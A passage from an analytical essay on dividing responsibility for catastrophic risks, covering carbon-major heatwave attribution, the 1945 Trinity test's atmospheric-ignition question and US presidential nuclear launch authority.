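The method holds everything outside the climate constant, including the global oil trade. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin estimate what would have happened without Chevron's emissions, but not what would have happened if Chevron had acted differently. They don't specify whether this hypothetical Chevron left its oil in the ground or sold it and somehow cleaned up the carbon dioxide. If it had left the oil in the ground, prices would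 have risen and other companies would have sold more, so the world would probably have avoided less than 0.025 °C of warming. How much less depends on how readily rivals would have replaced the oil.

They also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels, which they agree have been immense. They compare an oil company to a drug manufacturer, which is liable for failing to warn patients about side effects however useful the drug is. The comparison works better against a company that hid the danger than against one that admitted it and kept selling to customers who wanted the fuel anyway, although many of the people harmed by the heat were never customers.

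### Heatwaves

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database. For each one, they estimated how the probability of such heat depends on global temperature, and how much each of 180 producers had contributed to warming. They attribute 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 to these producers. The 14 largest contributed about as much as the other 166 combined. Climate change made 55 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, so they would have been virtually impossible without it.

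The emissions of the smallest producer, the coal company Elgaugol, were enough alone to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in a preindustrial climate. The emissions of the largest producer, the Soviet Union, were enough to do the same for 53 heatwaves.

Elgaugol accounts for about 0.01% of historical emissions, so it has warmed the planet by roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree. If it had left its coal in the ground while everyone else carried on as before, the 16 heatwaves would have been almost exactly as likely, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Elgaugol caused them. An event can become 10,000 times more likely and still be very unlikely, as when a chance of one in a trillion becomes one in a hundred million. According to Carbon Brief, Aramco's emissions made 51 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely and made all 213 hotter by an average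 of 0.04 °C. The temperature figure is a much better guide to the difference Aramco made.

Scientific American adds that many of the estimates for individual companies are very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. The disaster database is also patchy. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves it lists for these years were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, though these regions get plenty of extreme heat.

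Scientists disagree about whether such results establish blame. Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist at the University of Leipzig, told Scientific American that "we absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should". Gizmodo reported Quilcaille as saying that a scientist can show that each company contributes to heatwaves but can't assign legal responsibility for them. Quilcaille's more cautious position is better because the study measures how companies' emissions affected the weather, and blame also depends on what the companies controlled and knew.

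### Who else caused the same tonne

The main objection to counting by producer is that other people are also responsible for every tonne. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database come from customers burning the product. Aramco pumps the oil, but a driver chooses to burn it, a government builds the roads and sets the fuel tax, and investors pay for the well. We could divide the world's emissions among drivers and other users, among governments or among investors, and each division would total 100%. Quilcaille and colleagues accept that scientists can also assign emissions to countries or individuals, and describe their focus on businesses as a modelling choice that fills a gap in the research.

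Adding the producer's tonnes to the driver's would count the same emissions twice, and a court that charged both in full for the climate damage would collect the money twice. But it doesn't follow that the producer is responsible for only the 10% that comes from its own operations. A litre of petrol does its damage only if someone produces it and someone burns it. If nobody else would have stepped in, either of them could have prevented the damage by refusing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Whether the producer or the driver deserves more blame for that litre depends on what each of them controlled and knew.

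A driver controls one car and has almost no influence over oil companies, whose managers decide whether to open fields that will produce oil for decades. The managers can take months over the decision and pay for expert advice. They can also influence other people's choices by lobbying over climate policy. InfluenceMap grades companies from A+ to F on this lobbying. Of the nine large investor-owned producers it assessed, none scored above C and five scored D or below. The companies might dispute these grades because InfluenceMap campaigns for climate action, but lobbying clearly gives them a kind of control that their customers lack. A company that helps to defeat a climate law shares responsibility for the fuel its customers go on burning.

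The people who control a state-owned company may not work there. At the UN climate talks in November 2025, more than 80 countries proposed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. According to InfluenceMap, strong opposition from countries including Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India blocked it. Those four governments own or control four of the five largest producers (the fifth is Iranian). The managers of Coal India could hardly close their mines if the Indian government wanted them open, so much of the blame for the company's emissions may belong to ministers.

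Coal India also sells much of its coal to power stations, which supply hospitals and poor households as well as air-conditioned shopping malls. The needs of the poorest don't excuse everything the company sells, but it would be equally unfair to treat all of its emissions as if they came from luxury use.

Counting emissions by producer makes blame easier to assign, whether or not it makes anyone more blameworthy. New York has passed a law requiring large fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion towards the costs of climate change. Senator Krueger, who backed the bill, said the research behind the Carbon Majors database had made it possible to work out each company's emissions from its records. No one keeps such records for drivers, and billing each of them would cost more than it raised.

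Courts have been more cautious. A Peruvian farmer sued the German energy company RWE over the risk that melting glaciers posed to his community. In May 2025 a German court dismissed the case but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for climate harm. When Quilcaille's study came out that September, Gizmodo reported that no court had yet penalised an emitter for causing climate change.

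### What the companies knew

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how well the company's scientists had predicted global warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models for 12 of them, usually with outside researchers.

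Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's warming projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.20 °C per decade, about the same as in academic and government models from the period. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years, and they correctly dismissed the idea that an ice age was coming.

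In 1982 Exxon circulated a briefing on the greenhouse effect widely among its managers, with a graph of expected warming. Those managers were in the position of the host who has read the surveyor's letter about the balcony. Supran and colleagues list others who knew of the danger early:

| Who knew | Since at least |
|---|---|
| The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association | 1950s |
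| The coal industry | 1960s |
| Electric utilities, Total, General Motors and Ford | 1970s |
| Shell | 1980s |

In public, the oil companies often gave a different impression. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public communications about climate change promoted doubt. Both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, so they are not neutral about the companies' motives. But anyone can check the old projections against the temperature record.

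Supran and colleagues conclude that ExxonMobil knew as much as academic and government scientists did. Since governments had this knowledge too, and the company published some of its projections in journals, the charge that it kept a unique secret is weak. There is a stronger case that it misled people, which affects how we should judge its customers. Someone who bought a large car in 1995 because the science seemed unsettled was less able to foresee the harm than someone who buys one today, and the companies that spread the doubt are partly to blame for that ignorance.

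Some emissions came before anyone could reasonably have known they were harmful. Callahan and Mankin calculated the heat damage from a hypothetical company with 5% of global emissions, using three starting dates. The losses were $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion counting from 1977, the year of Exxon's first reported successful projection, and $2.5 trillion counting from 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus. Even if we excuse emissions before 1990 on the grounds of ignorance, about three-fifths of the damage remains.

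The incriminating documents come mainly from Western companies, and there is no similar study of what Coal India or Gazprom knew in 1980. This gap matters less because much of Aramco's and Gazprom's total emissions came recently, after newspapers had widely reported the science.

An executive who understood the projections and kept expanding production consciously disregarded a substantial risk. This was reckless if the risk was unjustifiable, but in 1982 an oil executive could point out that the world had no cheap substitute for oil. The world's need for energy did not, however, justify misleading the public about what burning oil would do.

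### Kemp's claim about powerful groups

Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, thinks that responsibility for climate change was never as diffuse as people suppose. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) calls climate change a tragedy of the elite, not the public. He claims that responsibility for every human-made catastrophic hazard is concentrated, and that the powerful producers of these hazards, whom he calls "Agents of Doom", have also done much to stop societies from responding. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, quotes an article in which he traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power".

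If Kemp is right, the people who run AI companies should be compared with the people who run oil companies rather than with billions of emitters. The difference in numbers would then be much smaller.

His evidence is strongest on why governments have done so little. He describes how the fossil fuel industry paid scientists to cast doubt on the science and set up fake community groups. He also says that Exxon used an industry association to coordinate opposition to climate policy from the 1980s onwards. This coordination makes the effective number of 80 misleading. If 80 companies each pump their own oil but pay for a single campaign, only a few of them may be running it.

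His case is weaker on the emissions themselves. He cites Oxfam research showing that the richest 1% of people produced 15% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 10% produced 52%. Those shares are very unequal, but a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, including many with ordinary jobs in rich countries who would not think of themselves as an elite. If we apply these shares to today's population, and assume that emissions are equal within the top 1%, the next 9% and everyone else, the effective number of contributors is about two billion. Inequality within each group would reduce that figure, but it would still be far larger than 80.

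Kemp also says that ExxonMobil and others promoted the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the idea, but it doesn't show that it is false. People want cheap fuel even without oil companies persuading them. When the French government planned to raise fuel taxes in 2018, protesters blocked roads across the country until it dropped the increase.

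Producers as a group could end emissions from fossil fuels by no longer extracting them, and so could consumers by no longer buying them. But producers can act together much more easily. The heads of the 32 largest companies could meet in one room, while two billion consumers have no way to make an agreement, let alone enforce one. That is a good reason to hold an oil executive more responsible than a driver, even if they contributed to the same tonne of emissions.

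No single fossil fuel executive controls the climate. If Aramco closed tomorrow and no other company replaced any of its oil, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement would fall by about 4%, and the planet would keep warming.

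## The Trinity test of 1945

On July 16, 1945, the United States set off the first nuclear explosion, a test called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier, some of the physicists working on the bomb had wondered whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The people in charge of Trinity could have removed this supposed danger entirely by cancelling the test, whereas an oil executive controls only part of the danger from emissions.

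### Teller's question

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight other participants, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group discussed a more powerful weapon, in which the heat from fission would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled Teller pointing out that two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and asking whether an atomic bomb might make this happen in the air.

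Nitrogen nuclei normally stay apart because their positive charges repel each other, but at very high temperatures they move fast enough to collide. The fear was that the bomb would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen began to fuse, and that the heat from this fusion would ignite the next layer of air and so spread the reaction around the world. There was a similar fear that hydrogen in the oceans might fuse.

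According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation there. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that a runaway reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later asked Konopinski to study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

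### Why the air doesn't burn

A fire spreads only if it heats the fuel next to it faster than it loses heat. In very hot air, nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. If G is the rate at which fusion releases energy at a given temperature, and L is the rate at which radiation carries it away, the reaction dies out whenever

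L / G > 1.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated this ratio in a report for Los Alamos. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electron volts, about a tenth of the energy from splitting a uranium nucleus. Even then, the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. They called its decline toward 1 at high temperatures the one disquieting feature of their results.

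No bomb could have made the air that hot. Bethe (1946) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a bomb's casing and other inert parts limit the surrounding air to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is twenty times hotter, and even there fusion takes millions of years to use up its fuel. Stars can sustain such slow fusion because their radiation escapes with great difficulty, whereas a fireball in the open air loses its heat almost at once.

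The bomb would also have had to heat a very large volume of air. Fast particles from nitrogen fusion can travel 57 metres before they stop, so a smaller fireball would lose many of them. Heating a ball of air with that radius to the dangerous temperature would take over a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, even if it burned with perfect efficiency, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Electrons in such a large fireball would lose extra energy through a form of Compton scattering.

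### What they knew before the test

The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ends less confidently. They admitted that the air might conceivably burn in some more complicated way, and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström, who compares Trinity to the release of a new AI model, says the test went ahead despite this inconclusive ending, but the three physicists finished the report in August 1946, thirteen months after the test.

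It is harder to establish what the physicists had on paper in July 1945. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague, and told Horgan that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. The official history of Los Alamos, written in 1947, describes an early calculation in which energy losses exceeded gains by a comfortable factor of 60 at about 35 billion degrees, a temperature far higher than the bomb could produce in air.

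Bethe's public statements became firmer. After the bombing of Japan, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley raised the fear again in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes this reply and a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who reported that extremely conservative calculations had led to the same conclusion.

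The earlier statements are a better guide to what the group could have known at the time. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that he thought the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a motive for making it sound safe by comparison, but he was still not describing the first test's risk as exactly zero.

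### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. In her account, Compton said he would not proceed if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure turned out to be slightly lower. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which would make the risk nine times smaller.)

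Bethe rejected the number but explained it differently over the years. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still haunted by the idea. In 2000, according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

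Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the probability attributed to Compton. The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. But Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, since Compton had every reason to correct such a damaging story and apparently never tried. Nautilus casts more doubt on the interview, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

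Compton may well have named three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, as Buck claims, since choosing a limit requires no calculation. But her claim that physicists then calculated a slightly smaller risk is almost certainly false.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at Compton's limit would have meant

2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900

expected deaths. That is a great many people to kill, on average, with a single test. But the Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. If we count only people alive at the time, the risk would have been worth taking if it shortened a war of that average deadliness by a day.

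The answer changes if we count future generations. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Three in a million of them is 30 billion. Kent argues for a much stricter limit even without counting future people. He calculates that, to be consistent with how governments regulate radiation, the risk of global catastrophe from an experiment should be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ per year. Compton's reported limit is three billion times higher.

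Whether a bomb can ignite the air depends on the laws of physics, so a three-in-a-million chance of ignition cannot mean that three of every million identical tests would ignite it. Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities in that sense. But the physicists could have made a mistake, and it is reasonable to ask how likely that was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their argument had a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and that one such error in 10,000 would have concealed a real danger. The chance of catastrophe, given what they knew, would then have been one in a million.

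Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that the Trinity scientists could have put the chance of error in their calculation that the test would not ignite the atmosphere as low as 1%. Scientists at Los Alamos did make an error in 1954, when they predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would have a yield of five megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected.

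Castle Bravo shows that experts can leave out a reaction, a mistake that pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen could not have fixed. It is less worrying as a guide to the size of the risk, because the Castle Bravo prediction was off by a factor of three, while the Trinity bomb fell short of the conditions for ignition by many factors of ten. Bethe also had separate evidence from the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water and do not explode at 20 million degrees. He admitted that this evidence was only supplementary, because astronomers' estimates of those temperatures also depended on theory.

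### Who decided, and who was never asked

The Berkeley group and Compton knew in 1942 about the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and by 1945 it was a familiar joke among the scientists. Before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would happen. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a chemist who advised the head of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

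General Leslie Groves ran the project for the army, and Oppenheimer ran the laboratory. In his interview with Horgan, Bethe mentions nobody above Compton who heard about the danger. Germany's leader did hear of a similar one. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a fission reaction would stop, and that Hitler was not pleased by the thought of ruling a glowing star. (Nautilus says this was not why Germany failed to pursue a bomb seriously.)

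Nobody consulted the other 2.3 billion people in the world, and they could not have objected because the project was secret. Bethe's public explanation of why they had been safe appeared eight months after the test, and the report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller remained classified until 1973.

Ord argues that neither a handful of scientists nor a single country was entitled to decide for humanity that the checking had been good enough. He adds that secrecy ruled out external review and the scientists had reason to want a reassuring answer, since the bomb would greatly benefit their country. In the scientists' favor, Teller, who had raised the alarm, worked on the later calculations himself. He had thought harder than anyone about how ignition might happen, although he also badly wanted to build bigger bombs.

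### How much blame

Causal share is the least concentrated of the four parts of authorship here. Ord reports that the American project employed about a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and that most of these workers did not know what they were making. They helped to build the bomb, much as oil workers help to produce emissions. But a few people at the top controlled the test, and a somewhat larger group of scientists knew about the ignition question. Groves or Oppenheimer could have postponed the test, while even Bethe could only have objected or resigned.

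If the air had been flammable, the Trinity test alone would have left the planet dead. It wasn't, so cancelling the test would not have prevented any ignition. That alone doesn't clear the group behind the test of blame, just as a man who fires a revolver at a sleeping person, believing that it may be loaded, acts terribly even if all the chambers are empty.

Whether each person was reckless depends largely on what he believed. Bethe was not reckless, because he was sure, with good grounds, that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Compton is harder to defend if he really believed there was a chance of almost three in a million, because he would then have knowingly accepted a risk to everyone. However, the experts he relied on had told Oppenheimer not to worry.

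Smith's test, whether a harm would need a special explanation, separates the two men in the same way. If the atmosphere had burned, physicists would have had to explain it by some unknown reaction. For Bethe, then, Trinity was more like making toast than playing Russian roulette. Someone who saw it as a lottery with a three-in-a-million chance of disaster would be closer to the man choosing among 100,000 revolvers.

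Foresight can also reduce blame as well as increase it. Knowing about a danger in advance usually makes people more blameworthy, and the group knew exactly what the danger would be. But they knew because they had looked for it, and their investigation gave them reason to think the test was safe. A team that never considered the danger would have had less foresight and deserved more criticism.

The war is a weaker defence for going ahead than the physics. In 1942 the Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Compton recalled thinking even then that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered. Japan was still fighting, so many people could have died because of a delay. Wartime secrecy explains why there was no public debate, but not why nobody used the three years after Teller's question to set up the checks that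 Ord suggests. A separate team of physicists could have studied the problem from scratch, and a "red team" could have made the strongest possible case against going ahead. Both could have worked in secret at little cost.

The group therefore deserves some blame for how it checked the risk, but probably not much for taking it. We can judge the group more confidently than most emitters because the test was a single act on a known date, and the few people in charge had discussed this specific danger. A driver can point to billions of other drivers, and Chevron can point to other producers such as Aramco, but Oppenheimer and Groves could not have pointed to anyone else if the test had ignited the atmosphere.

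Bethe thought the public should be worrying about atomic war instead of ignition. In his 1946 article he wrote that even scientists who saw a remote chance of ignition would agree that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger. Trinity contributed to that danger by showing that the bomb worked.

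## The authority to launch nuclear weapons

General Groves, who ran the Trinity test for the army, drafted the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Under the order, the air force was to attack one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, 1945, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order, and that President Truman did not initiate it.

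Truman took control of any further use of nuclear weapons in August 1945, and in 1948 the National Security Council put the rule in writing. This was the beginning of sole authority, the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The rule began as a safety measure, though many people now consider it dangerous. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Truman wanted to limit what his generals could do.

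### From warning to launch

The system that carries out the president's orders dates from the Cold War, when planners feared a surprise attack. Russian land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Knight-Boyle describes what would happen if such an attack seemed to be under way:

1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and alert command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Ground radars can confirm the missiles about 10 minutes after launch.
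2. **Emergency conference.** Officers bring increasingly senior people into a call, and finally the president, who may join before the radars have confirmed anything. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. Other advisers join if anyone can reach them.
3. **Choice.** A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", containing a book of prepared strikes. A former aide compared the list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose from it, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait.
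4. **Authentication.** The president gives a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code doesn't unlock any weapons. It only proves who is speaking.
5. **Order.** Within about a minute, the Pentagon can send the crews an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters, which includes the codes that do unlock the missiles.
6. **Launch.** The crews check the message against codes in a safe and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can take off two minutes after the order and submarine missiles after about 15 (Lewis says 12). Nobody can recall them.

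Waiting for the radars would take 10 of the 30 minutes, and sending and carrying out the order would take three more. That leaves 17 minutes for everything else, including finding the president. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason at a time like that.

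In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly alerted residents that a missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, by which time a real missile from Russia would have landed. The military's own sensors had detected nothing, but a similar mistake during a crisis could be much harder to dismiss.

A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would follow nearly the same steps without the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that the process could then be long, with extensive planning and regular briefings. But the president's power would be the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support the president's authority over nuclear weapons.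 None of the thousands of people who operate these systems has a veto.

### Officers who must obey or refuse

In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that launch officers didn't need to know this, removed him from the course and eventually discharged him.

Hering had found a gap, because the codes prove that an order is authentic but not that it is sane or lawful. Military law requires officers to disobey illegal orders, but Knight-Boyle points out that crews in underground bunkers wouldn't know why the president had given the order, or even whether the country was under attack. They would have to trust that their superiors had checked the order, and disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty.

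A few refusals might not stop a launch anyway. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew casts one vote by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough. If all the officers in three crews refused, the other two crews would still launch the missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer independently had a one in ten chance of refusing. A crew would then vote to launch with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and the chance of getting at least two votes out of five would be

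1 − 0.19⁵ − 5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴ ≈ 99.4%.

Even if each officer had a 50% chance of refusing, the squadron would launch about 37% of the time. If all five crews vote to launch, three would have to change their votes before either of the other two could prevent the launch by changing its own. Each crew's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is therefore 1/4. The president's is 1, because no crew would have launched without the order.

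The officers who receive the order directly from the president are in a much better position to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unprompted order would lead him to ask questions, and that he couldn't imagine his colleagues replying, "You got it, boss," though he conceded that they theoretically could. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultations and changes to the order more often than to outright refusal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is much easier to argue that a strike is legal, than about one who goes mad in peacetime.

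Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a check. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before carrying out a launch order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to block an order, and the officers below them could have ignored their instructions. Breaking the chain of command as a safeguard also sets a bad precedent, because another general might break it to start a war.

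On September 26, 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a genuine first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, but he later admitted he hadn't been sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

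Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he could influence what the people with that power believed. We can't know how much difference he made, because his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. Still, he had to judge whether a warning was real, while the crews in American bunkers would have almost nothing to judge. They would deserve little blame for obeying an order they had every reason to think was lawful. If they deserve more, it is because they agreed in advance to launch nuclear weapons without being able to ask why.

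### Counting states and warheads

Russia's president is in a similar position to America's. Blair (2007), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that both countries had set up their forces to fire before incoming missiles arrived, and called the process "going to war by checklist". Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, but it is unclear whether the president needs their agreement to launch. In Britain the prime minister alone can authorise a launch. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

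India and Pakistan formally involve more people in the decision to launch. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of India's weapons, and Pakistan's National Command Authority includes both ministers and military chiefs. But involving more people doesn't make a country safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes this year's US intelligence assessment that relations between the two countries "remain a risk for nuclear conflict".

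Nine states have nuclear weapons. As FJehn notes, the United States and Russia hold almost 90% of the warheads, and the other seven states hold the rest. If the two largest arsenals are about equal and the other seven states hold equal shares, the squared shares add up to

2 × 0.45² + 7 × (0.1/7)² ≈ 0.41,

and the effective number of contributors is about 2.5. It hardly changes if one country, such as China, has most of the remaining 10%. The same calculation gave about 80 for the companies that produce fossil fuels.

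This figure overstates how much we know, because the number of warheads a country has is a poor guide to the chance of war. It is a better measure of how much damage the country could do. A missile that can be launched in two minutes adds more to the risk of accidental war than a warhead in storage, and a small arsenal in the middle of a border crisis may be more dangerous than a large one when tensions are low. If the United States and Russia each scrapped half of their warheads, the effective number would rise from 2.5 to about 3, making the risk look more widely shared even though the other seven states had done nothing.

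The risk of war between two rivals is also hard to divide between them. Much of the danger from America's readiness to launch comes from the possibility of a Russian attack, real or imagined, and the reverse is true for Russia. The two sides' contributions don't have to add up to 100%, just as they don't for the company that produces a litre of petrol and the driver who burns it.

### Who ought to decide

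Two bills in the current US Congress would restrict sole authority. One, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. The other, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify that any first-strike order is valid and legal. Congress has passed neither, and both will lapse when its term ends in January 2027. Dumbacher observes that few members have signed on to such legislation. The Congressional Research Service's list of proposals for reducing nuclear risk, updated on November 19, 2026, includes reports, briefings and talks with Russia and China, but no limit on the president's authority to launch.

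Knight-Boyle raises reasonable objections to these bills. Lawyers could dispute whether a strike counts as first use or retaliation, and restricting the president's wartime command of the armed forces might be unconstitutional. She also thinks it undemocratic to give an unelected defense secretary an effective veto. The weakness of that check may be a bigger problem, because a president can dismiss a defense secretary who refuses to certify an order.

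The issue became more urgent in 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned that President Trump had many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. At the end of October, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent him from launching a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (Common Dreams, 2026).

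Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues more radically in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that sole authority gives the president a decision that belongs to the people. In her account, the US Constitution puts two checks on war. Congress must declare it, and many people must agree to fight it, because a government with conventional weapons needs large numbers of soldiers, who can object or desert. Scarry reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a guarantee that military power will stay spread across the population. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president can use them to kill millions of people without a debate or an army. She concludes that the weapons are incompatible with democratic government and that the country should get rid of them.

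Blair reached a similar diagnosis, telling The Daily Princetonian (2017) that "right now it's a monarchy", but he wanted more democracy in the decision.

The launch rules support Scarry's point about soldiers. Mass refusal would stop the fighting in a conventional war, but in a missile squadron four willing officers in two crews can be enough for a launch. The case for her point about Congress is less clear. Presidents have fought several large conventional wars since Congress last declared war in 1942, so nuclear weapons are not their only means of avoiding a declaration. Scarry thinks that having nuclear weapons led presidents to ignore Congress in conventional wars too, which is possible but hard to prove. Congress has also funded the arsenal for eighty years, which is some evidence that it consents to owning the weapons, though not to a particular use of them.

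Even a vote in Congress would leave out most of the people at risk. Americans could vote against representatives who approved a strike, but the inhabitants of the target city could not, and neither could people in other countries who might die in the war that followed. Scarry's argument explains why a president shouldn't make the decision alone on behalf of Americans, but not how Americans could acquire the right to make it on behalf of everyone else.

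Defenders of the current system reply that deterrence needs speed. Congress asked for a study of the short time presidents have to decide, and in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the option to launch promptly. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it knows the United States can respond at once. They add that if deterrence failed, a fast response might still help, for example by destroying enemy weapons before they were used. They accept that rushing a decision increases the risk of miscalculation, and recommend better warning systems and more training for the president's advisers.

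If this is right, sole authority and prompt launch may endanger the world less than the alternatives. Nuclear war could start through a deliberate attack or by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt launch cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.3% to 0.2%. The total risk would fall if prompt launch also raised the chance of war by mistake from 0.01% to 0.05%, but would grow if it raised that chance to 0.2%. Nobody can measure either chance reliably, so both sides of the debate depend heavily on judgment.

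The need for speed doesn't justify letting one person order a first strike, because a president who isn't under attack has time to consult Congress. It is a better argument for sole authority to retaliate, and even many critics agree that a president couldn't wait for a vote with missiles in the air. But the president doesn't have to fire before the missiles land. Dumbacher notes that American forces could survive an attack and still retaliate, which gives an enemy a strong reason not to start a war.

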